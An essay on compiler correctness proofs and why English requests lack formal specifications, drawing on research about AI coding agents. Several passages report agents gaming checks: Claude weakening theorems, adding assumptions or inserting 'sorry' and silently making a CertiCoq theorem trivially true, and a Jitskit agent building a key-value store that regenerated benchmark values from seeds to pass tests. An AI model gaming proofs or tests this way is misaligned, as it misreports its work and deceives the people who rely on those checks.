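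One optimisation moves assignments out of loops so that the program performs them only once. An early version assumed that if a loop sets x to a constant, x keeps that value throughout the loop. That is false if the loop sets x to 1 and later to 2, and in such cases the checker rejected the certificate. When a loop set x only once, the assumption held and the checker accepted the certificate. Rinard counts this as a strength of the method, because a compiler can safely use an optimisation that is correct only in some cases. The checker also rejected some correct certificates. It could compare a variable with a constant only if the variable came first, and removing this restriction meant revising the checker and its proof.

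The arrangement allowed very quick changes. Claude suggested a new way to decide which variables to keep in registers and wrote the change within minutes. The new method made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. No proof had to change, and Rinard started using the new version without reading the code. The drawback is slow compilation. One benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with optimisations and about one second without them.

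The proofs missed at least one kind of bug. Axon's register allocator used x18, a register that macOS reserves on ARM processors. Claude's semantics describes the hardware, which treats x18 like any other register, and Rinard thinks a correctness proof could easily have missed the problem. A test caught it when a program compiled with Axon gave a different result from a reference version. The semantics also differs from the processor on an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. The processor rounds the result once, whereas the semantics rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Rinard looked through both semantics and found them broadly plausible, but didn't audit them rigorously.

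Claude also tried to avoid difficult proofs. It weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or wrote "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and argued that this was acceptable. Lean warns about every "sorry", but it cannot detect that a theorem is weaker than the one its user wanted.

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, faced the same problem with CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Coq's own programming language. One of its passes names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes a = g(x) followed by f(a). Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related pass correct, and an earlier attempt to prove this one correct had failed. Using the older proof as a template, Claude Code produced 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou directed it, reviewed the results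 and repaired two commands by hand.

The theorem covers only programs that terminate. For programs that run forever, the usual technique is to show that if the source program is still running after n steps, the target program is still running after some number of steps that is at least n. This technique fails here because the pass can reduce the number of steps a program takes. A simple function call, for example, takes three steps in the source language and two in the target language. Instead of reporting the difficulty, Claude removed "at least n" from the theorem and chose zero as the number of target steps. Every program is still running after zero steps, so the new statement was easy to prove but worthless. The change was discovered only during work on the final theorem, when Claude also identified the obstacle and explained it in a comment.

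Paraskevopoulou notes that nobody could reproduce this run exactly, because the model's output is random. This does not affect the theorem, because the proof is now a fixed text that anyone can recheck with Rocq at any time.

### Correctness statements that the model doesn't write

A model can't weaken a theorem if it has no control over how the theorem is stated. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project (February 2026) relied on this to translate the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean. The book contains 1,276 definitions and theorem statements, and more than 90% of them depend on earlier ones. For each item, a program read the Rocq source and generated the theorem that any correct translation would have to satisfy.

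A model then wrote a translation in Lean. An existing tool converted the Lean code back into Rocq, because a theorem about two pieces of code needs both in the same language. The model also had to prove in Rocq that the original and the converted translation were equivalent. Finally, a grader checked that the proof was valid, proved the generated theorem, and introduced no unsupported assumptions. If any check failed, the model tried again.

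Models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 items (97%) without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the translations required about 215,000 lines of proof, which would have taken people two and a half years to write.

People still had to decide what "equivalent" should mean, and the obvious definition was too weak. It counts two data types as equivalent if values of each can be converted to the other and back without loss. By this definition, all true logical statements are equivalent, since it is trivial to get from a proof of one to a proof of another. The statement "my C++ compiler is correct", if true, could then be translated as "1 = 1". Theorem Labs therefore required the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole. The grader also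 had to prevent a subtler shortcut. If some Rocq code merely assumed that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, for example, a model could define them in Lean as an empty set and still keep the assumptions about them. The resulting contradiction would let it prove anything, including that all its translations were correct.

Once these decisions were right, they applied to every item in the book and would apply to other Rocq code too. Compiler correctness theorems have the same advantage because their source language also has a formal meaning, so software can work out what a correct translation of each program must do.

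The proofs can also come from an automatic tool instead of a language model. Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, presents a tool that takes the definition of a compiler for a previously unseen language and proves the compiler correct without hints from the user. Chlipala believes it is the first such tool, since earlier ones were tied to particular languages. Like CryptOpt's validator, it uses e-graphs to explore many equivalent forms of an expression.

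The tool handles compilers for functional languages in which every intermediate form of a program has types that rule out crashes. It doesn't work on compilers like GCC. One pass in such a functional-language compiler rewrites functions so that they never return. In Chlipala's example, a function that squares x receives a second argument, k, which is a function, and calls k with the result instead of returning it. This is closer to how a processor works, because a processor only jumps from one place in the code to another.

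### A C compiler without a proof

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, about a compiler that has no correctness proof. Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote its 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

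Carlini relied on tests instead of a theorem, and most of the work went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini writes that the checks must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks on every change.

The test suites contained many small programs, so each agent could work on a different failure. But the Linux kernel was a single enormous program, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If not, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Some bugs appeared only when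 the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and Carlini needed another technique to find these pairs.

Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, tested the compiler independently. It did well on small, correct C programs but was very poor at detecting programs that break the rules of C. At least one of its optimisations was present in the code but did nothing. Checking the output of correct programs would reveal neither fault. Both would also be compatible with refinement, which doesn't require a compiler to reject invalid programs or make correct ones faster. The more serious gap is that the tests don't show whether the compiler handles other correct programs properly, and the 1% of failures in the test suites shows that it got some correct programs wrong.

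GCC could serve as the reference because the two compilers already share a meaning for C, even if that meaning is partly defined in English. The Rocq textbook also had a formal meaning before any model translated it. When the standard of correctness is fixed in advance, a model's randomness is not an obstacle, and even helps when a first attempt fails. If the source S is a request in English, a model can still take the place of Comp and produce a program T. But Validate(S, T) is difficult, because someone would first have to define which behaviours S allows.

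## What a requirement in English leaves open

When someone asks for a program, their intent is what they want, including things they would never think to mention. A requirement is what they say should be true in the world, for instance "stop people getting into the zoo without paying". A formal specification is narrower, since it covers only how the program may behave.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that intent has no authoritative written form. Writing part of it down produces a requirement, which may be incomplete or wrong. Checking it requires going back to the people who wanted the program.

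A compiler's developers never have to choose a specification, because their theorem covers every specification. A translator from English starts at an earlier stage, with a requirement, and has to produce a program from it.

### The turnstile at the zoo

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, which explains how a requirement and a specification fit together. Their condition is short:

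```
S, K ⊢ R
```

Here S is a specification, though in earlier sections it stood for a source program. K is a set of facts about the world that hold whatever the program does, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the right side from the left. For a complete example, Zave points readers to a slightly older paper about a turnstile.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in a slot and pushes a barrier, which then keeps turning by itself and gently pushes the visitor in. A small computer can lock and unlock the barrier, and the job is to write its program.

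R has two parts. Nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be able to enter. The first part means there are never more entries than coins. Coins and entries don't have to alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class and then send the children through.

R can't serve as the specification, because it is about people entering and the computer can't detect that. The turnstile's wiring only tells it about coins and pushes. The computer can't make anyone pay either, so S has to be about locking and unlocking. Leaving out some details, it says:

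- If the barrier is locked and somebody has paid for an entry that nobody has used, unlock it within 250 milliseconds.
- If there have been as many pushes as coins, don't unlock it.
- If there have been as many pushes as coins and the barrier is unlocked, lock it in less than 760 milliseconds.

The last of these depends on K, which contains three facts about the turnstile:

- Every entry needs a push of its own.
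- Nobody can push a locked barrier.
- At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, because a hydraulic damper slows the barrier down.

The first part of R now follows. Suppose the pushes have just used up all the coins. The next push can't come for 760 milliseconds, and by then the computer has locked the barrier, which stays locked until someone inserts another coin. So there are never more pushes than coins, and since every entry needs a push, there are never more entries than coins.

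The 760 milliseconds are useful as well as safe. If the computer waits before locking the barrier, the next visitor may insert a coin first, and then the computer doesn't need to lock it.

But suppose the damper wears out and the barrier now takes only 400 milliseconds to turn. One visitor pays and goes through, and a second pushes the barrier 450 milliseconds after the first. A program that waits 700 milliseconds before locking hasn't locked it yet, so the second visitor gets in free. The program still meets S, and a proof that it does would still be valid. R has failed because one of the facts in K is no longer true.

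Other facts are easier to overlook. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, University of Waterloo lecturers Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) list some for a similar turnstile at a park: the fence has to be too high to jump and too deep to burrow under, the power has to stay on, and the coin box must never fill up. In their traffic-light example, S is that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and R is that cars on those roads don't collide. Getting from S to R requires assuming that drivers obey the lights and that their brakes work. Steel walls that pop up whenever a light turns red would remove the need to assume that drivers obey, but few cities would pay for them. Where power cuts are common, a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in every direction may be worth having. The choice of what to include in K therefore depends partly on cost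 and risk, and a request for traffic-light software is unlikely to settle it.

CompCert's proof also assumes some facts about processors, but those facts are the same for every program CompCert compiles. The damper matters only for one kind of turnstile, and somebody has to find out about it.

Sometimes nobody can prove R because R is too strong. If R means literally that everyone who has paid is able to enter, no program can ensure it, since a police cordon might block the way. Jackson and Zave settled for a weaker version, that the machine won't prevent another entry. They also had to decide what the requirement was about. If the zoo's owners ultimately care about profit, a developer could reasonably suggest free entry, or selling the land.

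### Removing duplicates from a list

Some requests leave a lot open even though they involve hardly any facts about the world. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

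Both readings raise further questions. If one copy of the 2 stays, is it the first or the last? Should the numbers stay in their original order, or is the user going to want them sorted? These questions alone allow five programs:

| What the program does | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | [4, 2, 3, 2, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [4, 2, 3, 1] |
| Keeps the last copy of each number | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [4, 3, 2, 1] |
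| Keeps one copy of each number and sorts | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Removes every repeated number | [1, 3, 4] | [4, 3, 1] |
| Removes every repeated number and sorts | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 4] |

Lahiri's list produces only three different results, so a user who tried the program on that list alone couldn't tell all five apart.

Each program could either change the list itself or leave it alone and return a new one, which matters if another part of the software still needs the original. That makes ten programs. With whole numbers it is clear when two items are equal, but with customers' names it isn't. If "Anna" and "anna" may or may not be duplicates, there are at least twenty programs, no two of which do the same thing on every list. Every further independent yes-or-no question doubles the number.

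The C standard deliberately leaves the order of the calls in f() + g() open, but a user who asks for duplicates to be removed hasn't approved all twenty programs that fit the request. They probably have a few of them in mind and would be annoyed by the rest.

According to Lahiri, a typical model responds to the request with a line of Python that keeps the first copy of each number. That may well be what most people mean. A human developer who wasn't sure could ask, or might know what the list was for. Lahiri argues that the model instead relies on patterns in its training data that have no connection to this particular user.

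Writing the requirement more formally helps, but it can still allow wrong results. For a user who wants to remove all copies of any repeated number, Lahiri gives two conditions that a computer can check. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. These conditions rule out [1, 2, 3, 4], but they allow [4, 3, 1] because they don't constrain order. They also allow [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate.

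### Why requests fall short

"Remove duplicates" is ambiguous because it has two meanings. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of "prioritize VIP traffic", which a company's networking and billing teams may understand differently. Vague words have a similar effect. In early 2025, Max Woolf repeatedly told Claude Sonnet 3.5 to "write better code". *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports that the code got faster, but that the model also added many useless features, since "better" can also mean having more features. Woolf later asked newer models for speed, with benchmarks and explicit constraints, and got code that ran between 2 and 20 times as fast.

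A request can also be clear but incomplete. "Put and get values", another example from Krentsel and colleagues, doesn't specify whether a stored value has to survive a crash. A model may fill such a gap with a rule of its own, such as deleting every entry after thirty days. Several agents working on the same program may fill the gap in different ways. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) studies this problem with agents that write their parts independently and have to agree on choices that the specification leaves implicit.

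People leave out some requirements because they seem too obvious to mention. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a database with a memory budget of 8 GB. The first version that worked at all used 8.0 GB before it had done anything, and it ran out of memory within the first 30 seconds of the test. The agent had given the whole budget to the index, which finds entries, and had left nothing for handling requests. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some room. After they added a field for this to the specification, the same agent left about 15% of the memory free.

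Omissions like this are hard to prevent by asking people to write more. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state the rule they are applying. The team knew that a database needs spare memory, but they wrote it down only after a crash.

Two demands can each be clear and still be impossible to meet together. A company might want every request encrypted and every reply sent within a strict time limit. If encryption takes too long, the system can't meet both demands, and the company's instructions don't specify which one to relax. The model could detect the conflict, but the company should decide how to resolve it.

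The hardest preferences to capture are those that people haven't formed yet. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a company whose agent handles refunds. Nobody realises that a person should approve refunds of more than a thousand dollars until the agent pays one. The developers might not have learned this by asking the company beforehand, because nobody there had thought about it.

### A database that didn't store its data

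Liu and colleagues also describe a program that passed its tests without doing its job. They built Jitskit, a group of agents that writes key-value stores, which are simple databases that keep each value under a key and return it on request. The agents design a store for one use, test it, and revise it many times to make it faster.

After about twelve rounds without progress, one store became about six times faster. This surprised a team member, who read the code and found that the part meant to look up stored values contained a random number generator.

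YCSB, the benchmark that supplied the test data, calculates each value from its key and a small starting number called a seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. The results were identical to the original values, and every check passed.

A sample specification in the same paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB. With this trick, the seeds would need only 4 GB, so everything would fit in memory and the store would never have to read from disk.

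Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, later told the story at a conference, and Lorica (2026) retells it in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. The store never kept the values at all, so if a customer had saved an address, the store couldn't have returned it even a second later. This fault is worse than a loss of durability, in which a store loses its data when the machine restarts.

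Krentsel and colleagues blame both the requirement and the assumptions about the world. They argue that the requirement should have been that the store keep whatever values its users supply, and that the tests should have used unpredictable values. Their criticism of the requirement is debatable, because under the sample specification a read must already return the last value written, and the store would have broken that rule as soon as someone saved an ordinary address. If the agent was working from similar wording, the requirement was adequate and only the test data was at fault. To remedy the problem, Liu and colleagues mainly changed the tests, adding hidden randomness to the values and checking that they survive a restart.

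Another of their stores shows how much can depend on K. Databases normally use a formula called a hash function to decide where to put each entry. In one set of test data, the keys were whole numbers with hardly any gaps, so the agent dropped the formula and used the key itself as the position. This was very fast, but with other kinds of keys, different entries would have shared a position and the store would have silently returned wrong results. Liu and colleagues count this as cheating, but add that if the real keys were going to follow the same pattern, that should be in the specification, and the same code would then be a legitimate optimisation.

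### How often agents misunderstand requests

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. An agent changes the project's code and succeeds if the result passes a set of tests. When OpenAI and others screened the tasks to make a cleaner version, they removed those with vague descriptions and those whose tests rejected valid solutions. Krentsel and colleagues cite a later audit of the cleaner version, in which 7.8% of the solutions that had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. The screening makes scores easier to interpret, but the remaining requests are clearer than usual.

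*SWE-RPG* (2026) examines the stage at which coding agents fail. It combined three agents, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, with six models and ran each of the 18 pairings twice. On average they completed 31.5% of the tasks, and the best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3, completed 49.7%. About 35% of the failures came from requirement clarification, which means working out what the request called for. Writing the code accounted for 22% and planning for 11%. In a check of 50 runs, the results agreed with a consensus of human reviewers 92% of the time.

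Requirement clarification accounted for between 24.5% and 46.0% of failures, depending on the pairing. If 35% is typical, agents failed for this reason in roughly a quarter of all runs. The share of requests that are incomplete could be higher or lower, because an agent can miss something that a careful reader would have found in the project's existing code, and it can also guess correctly what a request leaves out, so that nobody notices the gap.

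A high score doesn't show that an agent understood the request either. In *Building to the Test* (2026), two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a data table in a different web framework, as a library other programmers could reuse. The result was checked with 222 hidden tests. The study concludes that coding agents deliver what people check rather than what they request.

Krentsel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that asking questions before writing code reduces bugs. But an agent that asked every possible question about a list of names would soon become tiresome, so it has to choose when to ask. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that it look for cases where plausible readings of the request lead to different results, and ask about those. It should also ask when it meets a case unlike any that people have already decided, such as the first very large refund.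 An agent that works for fourteen hours, as Dix's did, may have nobody to ask. Krentsel and colleagues would then let it take only steps that people can undo.

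## The argument that faithful translation has no general specification

At least twenty programs fit a request to remove duplicates from a list of names, and nothing in the request picks one of them. The developers of a C compiler never face this problem, because the semantics of C already assigns a set of possible behaviours to every program. The contrast suggests an argument that a translator from English can't have a correctness theorem like a compiler's:

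1. A theorem about a translator's correctness relates the meaning of its input to the meaning of its output.
2. Somebody must therefore have defined the meaning of every input that the translator accepts, independently of the translator.
3. Nobody has such a definition that takes requirements in English to sets of acceptable programs.
4. So nobody can state the theorem for a translator from English, and better software for finding proofs doesn't help.

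This conclusion doesn't rule out specifying a particular request exactly. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of a program that splits a number C into factors. The first specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A program can provably meet it and still answer 1 and 14 when C is 14. Ruling out 1 doesn't help much, because the program may then answer −1 and −14. Smith stops there and concludes that it is hard to write a specification that captures what one wants. But if A and B have to be whole numbers greater than 1, the only answer for 14 is 2 and 7, in either order. Once somebody also decides what the program should do with 13, which has no such factors, little is left to specify.

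A translator from English may still be reliable without a general specification of faithful translation. Programmers have always worked from English requirements without a theorem to guarantee the result. Smith observes that we describe people as reliable rather than correct, and we learn from experience who is reliable. People could come to rely on a language model in the same way.

### Meaning and the translator

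The first premise dates back at least to McCarthy's abstract *Proving Compilers Correct* (1974), which explains that proving a compiler correct also requires formalising the syntax and semantics of both languages. A useful theorem about a translator's output doesn't always require this. Proof-carrying code, for example, would let a checker confirm that a model's program is memory-safe without looking at the English. But this wouldn't guarantee anything about the translation, because a program that had nothing to do with the request could be memory-safe too.

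The second premise is limited to "every input that the translator accepts" because a translator may reject some inputs. CompCert reports an error for some programs, and a translator from English could reject all but a few carefully worded requests. The argument is about translators that, like today's models, accept whatever people type.

The demand for independence looks more doubtful, since some real languages don't meet it. In practice, the Solidity compiler solc determines what a Solidity contract means. A company could give every English request a definite meaning in the same way, by freezing one version of a language model, removing its randomness, and declaring that a request means whatever program the model writes. Someone could then try to prove that a second translator always agrees with the frozen model. But the frozen model itself would be correct by definition, whatever it wrote.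 This convention is tolerable for Solidity because programmers can learn what solc does and write their contracts accordingly. Someone who asks for duplicates to be removed hasn't agreed to any such convention and will complain if the program removes the wrong numbers.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) also insist on independence in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, although they are writing about individual programs. They argue that checking a program against its specification is worthwhile only if people derived the two independently, and that in real projects people keep changing each to fit the other. Their concern applies to a model that writes both the program and its specification, because one misreading of the request can end up in both. It applies less to CompCert, because people outside the project can check its semantics of C.

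Another objection is that a translator from English should not be held to a higher standard than a compiler. A compiler has to preserve a program's meaning as written, even if the programmer meant something else. If a C programmer types < instead of <=, CompCert preserves the mistake, and nobody considers that a bug in CompCert.

People want a translator from English to code to do better than follow their words literally. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, Dijkstra recalls that programmers had long resented computers for obeying instructions that contained an obvious mistake, and hoped that machines that understood their native language would be more sensible. A translator faithful only to the words would disappoint them, though they could at least reason about it if the words had a definite meaning.

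### Formal semantics for English

Parts of English have a formal semantics. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague argued that there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic, and wrote a semantics for a fragment of English to show it. Much like McCarthy and Painter's semantics for sums, it pairs each rule for building a phrase with a rule for calculating the phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

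A sentence such as "every user has a password" gets two meanings:

```
for every user u, there is a password p such that u has p
there is a password p such that, for every user u, u has p
```

Under the first reading, users can each have their own password, while under the second they all share one. The semantics defines exactly how the readings differ, but not which one is meant. A reader chooses the first because sharing a password would defeat its purpose. "Every employee has a chief executive" has the same form, but a reader who has a single company in mind chooses the second.

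A semantics of this kind also leaves most of the vocabulary open. It shows how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of "user" and "password", but it doesn't define who counts as a user. Context has to supply a threshold for words such as "recent" and "large", and a referent for "it" and "the file". Montague's fragment also contained only statements, which are true or false, whereas a request is neither, but linguists have since extended the method to questions and commands. The dependence on context is harder to remove. A semantics that leaves out context will allow all twenty programs for removing duplicates, and a translator proved correct against it may return any of them.

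Controlled languages remove some of the ambiguity by restricting what people can write. Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since the 1990s, looks like ordinary English, but its rules give each sentence a single logical form. Quantifiers apply in the order in which they appear, so "every user has a password" allows users to have different passwords. To require a shared password, the writer must put "there is a password that every user has". Another rule attaches phrases such as "with a code" to the verb, so "a customer inserts a card with a code" means that the customer uses a code to insert the card. Someone who means that the card has a code must write "a card that has a code".

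For a language like this, one can state and prove that a translator preserves meaning, at least once the vocabulary is defined. The third premise therefore doesn't hold for every language that looks like English. But users don't write their requests in Attempto, so somebody has to rewrite them, and the theorem about the translator doesn't cover that step.

The resemblance to English can even make mistakes harder to notice. Dijkstra warned that when programming languages borrow plain English or ordinary mathematical notation, the familiar words will mislead someone who checks a program and understands the problem but knows nothing of programming. That person will probably be satisfied on recognising the problem. The sentence about the customer with the card is a good example, because most readers would approve it without suspecting that the code goes with the act of inserting.

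Dijkstra thought it a mistake to regard formal notation as a burden, because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that mathematics took off in Western Europe thanks to the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer science would consist mainly of ways to get from those languages to a well-defined formal system. Attempto's rules fit that guess fairly well. He also suspected that machines programmed in a native language would be as difficult to make as to use. They were difficult to make, but Dix used one to build a working database feature in fourteen hours. Whether Dijkstra was right about using them depends on how much precision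 the task needs.

### The C standard is also in English

The C standard is written in English, so CompCert's developers had to turn English into a formal definition too. If that is possible for C, it may be possible for other requirements.

No proof can show that a formal definition matches the informal idea it is meant to capture. De Millo and colleagues begin their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness is the same as a vague intuitive feeling for it, and answered that "intuition is the final authority". Intuition is also the final authority on whether a semantics for C, or a specification for a list of names, matches what people meant. Barwise notes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that it is not uncommon for people to introduce errors when they turn an English description into a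 formal specification.

CompCert's developers had to formalize the meaning of C only once for all C programs, and a mistake in their semantics may affect thousands of programs, so many people have a chance to notice it. A specification of a company's refund rules covers one program, and perhaps only one person will ever compare it with what the company wants. The next request needs its own specification, and checking this one does not help anyone write it.

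De Millo and colleagues describe two kinds of specification. Those for well-known algorithms are short, general and stable for decades. Those for real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, fit only one organisation, and change daily or even hourly. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A programming language's definition is far longer than an algorithm's, but it is general and changes slowly enough for people to keep up. A request for payroll software is much more like the railway's payroll specification.

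The third premise can hold even though people have turned the English description of C into a formal definition, with a lot of effort and some mistakes. They did it for one document, but a translator that accepts any request would need a method that works for every request.

### The programs a user would accept

Perhaps correctness can be defined by the user's intent instead of the English. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines U as the set of all programs that would satisfy that intent. A program p is correct if and only if p ∈ U.

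U usually contains many programs. If the user wants a copy of a project stored in git, for instance, one program may install git first and another may assume it is already installed. A user who has git will be happy with the second and probably won't mind the first. U can also depend on things the request leaves out. Someone who asks for a file at a certain location probably has some idea of what should be in it and who should own it.

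With this definition, one can write down something that looks like a compiler theorem:

```
Translate(r) = OK(p)  ⇒  p ∈ U
```

Here r is the request. Taken literally, this contradicts the conclusion that nobody can state the theorem, but nobody can use the statement. Councilman and colleagues point out that nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's mind and the user may not be able to read programs. There might not even be an algorithm to list the members of U.

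There is a second problem, which would remain even if somebody could look inside the user's mind. U depends on the user as well as on the request. Suppose that two people each type "remove duplicates". One wants to keep a copy of each repeated number, and the other wants none left. Call their sets U₁ and U₂. No program is in both. If the translator sees only the request and answers it with some program p, then p is wrong for at least one of them. The theorem is therefore false for every translator that answers this request, however clever it is. (A translator that always refuses would satisfy it, as usual.)

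Choosing programs at random doesn't solve this problem. A random translator might satisfy the first person with probability q₁ and the second with probability q₂, but no program satisfies both, so q₁ + q₂ can't exceed 1. At least one of them will therefore get an acceptable program no more than half the time. If nine people in ten want to keep one copy of each number, a translator that always keeps one copy will be right for nine in ten of those who ask, which is the best it can do without finding out more about what each person wants.

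More information helps the translator. Its input could include the user's files, earlier conversations, or the user's answer to a question. Whatever the input includes, a translator that always produces a program can be correct only if, for every possible input, some program is acceptable to everyone who might have supplied that input. One good question is enough to distinguish the two people in the example, but nobody knows how many questions it would take for requests in general.

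Two C programmers could also write identical functions and want different results. This causes no trouble for CompCert, because by choosing C they have accepted that its semantics determines what their programs mean. If one of them doesn't get the result they wanted, the fault is in the program. People who write in English have not accepted that any such semantics determines what their text means.

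It may not even be clear whose set U is. Smith imagines a chain that starts with people who want peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons' designers ask for systems to monitor radar, and eventually a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two voltages. If a program is correct when it does what somebody intended, it matters a good deal whose intention counts. And because the company had never thought about large refunds, part of U didn't exist until the agent paid one.

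Better provers can't supply the missing specification, because a prover establishes that a statement follows from others, and the statements it would need are facts about a particular person. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) treats whether a program adheres to its specification as a question for formal methods, entirely separate from whether the specification serves its purpose, which usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world. Fedorin adds that people already ask a similar question about the enormous mathematical proofs that language models have produced, namely whether they prove what they are supposed to. A more capable model may well guess a user's intent correctly more often, which would benefit users, but it still wouldn't prove that the guess was right.

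### What competent readers would accept

If individual users are too unpredictable, a panel could judge translations instead. A program would be an acceptable translation of a request if most competent readers, given the request and the program's behaviour, judged that it does what was requested. This definition assigns a set of programs to every request and doesn't depend on the translator. It also resembles how people settle disputes about contracts and exam answers. It therefore appears to refute the third premise.

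It does show that the premise needs a qualification. A definition that supports a theorem must be precise enough to reason from. McCarthy and Painter could write their proof by working through their semantics one clause at a time. With the panel, one has to ask for its verdict on each new request. Nobody knows a set of rules that would predict the verdict for all requests, so there are no clauses from which to build a proof.

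The panel does make it possible to measure how often a translator fails. Suppose a translator answers 300 requests, chosen at random from those people make, and the panel accepts every answer. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so one can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. That assurance is good enough for many purposes, and it is more than most software comes with. However, it applies only to requests like those in the sample and to the version of the model that produced the answers, whereas CompCert's theorem covers even programs unlike any its developers had in mind.

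The measurement also depends on how accurate the judges are. Lahiri reports a small study in which 15 professional developers judged whether code written by a model was correct. They were right 40% of the time, and 84% of the time when a tool showed them examples of inputs and outputs to approve or reject. A panel that only read the code would evidently be a poor standard.

Even unanimous judges can miss what one user meant. Councilman and colleagues asked six language models for a program in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central computer called the controller. The request was to copy a file from one location to another, which could mean copying it within the remote computer, from the controller to the remote computer, or from the remote computer to the controller. The researchers meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six models always wrote code that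 copied the file from the controller. A panel that agreed with the models could reasonably claim to know what the sentence usually means, but the person asking would still have the wrong program.

### The debate about proving programs

Computer scientists argued about the step from informal requirements to formal programs long before language models existed. De Millo and colleagues started the best-known round of this debate in 1979 by predicting that program verification would fail. Their main argument was that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, generalise it and use it. They thought nobody would ever do this with the proof of a program, which is long and shallow. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message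 "VERIFIED". The programmer still wouldn't know how dependable the program was, or what would happen outside its working limits. They also thought that no real program would ever get that message.

In "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised, almost in passing, what they called a fundamental logical objection to verification. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the transition between them must be informal. They said they wouldn't reject verification on this ground, because informality didn't bother them, but they wondered how people who believed in formal proof could accept an informal step.

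The paper damaged the field. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), funders cut back and students were told to stay away. The same post agrees that it is difficult even to state what one wants to prove about a program, whereas it is usually clear what a theorem in mathematics should say.

The prediction turned out to be wrong. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cites machine-checked proofs about processors, parts of operating systems and optimising compilers, including Leroy's. For the logical objection, it quotes W. D. Maurer's 1979 reply that a correctness proof has a formal step, showing that the program meets its specification, and an informal step, showing that the specification meets the users' expectations. Maurer held that neither is valid without the other, and so defended the formal step while conceding the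 informal one. Lamport's note on a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* similarly says that the original paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them.

Smith took up the informal step in a talk on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented this. The designers' model of the world left out the moon, and they would have written the specification from the same model. A proof would have shown that the specification and the program agreed. Smith proposes calling this agreement "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He says we have no theory of the relation between the model and the world.

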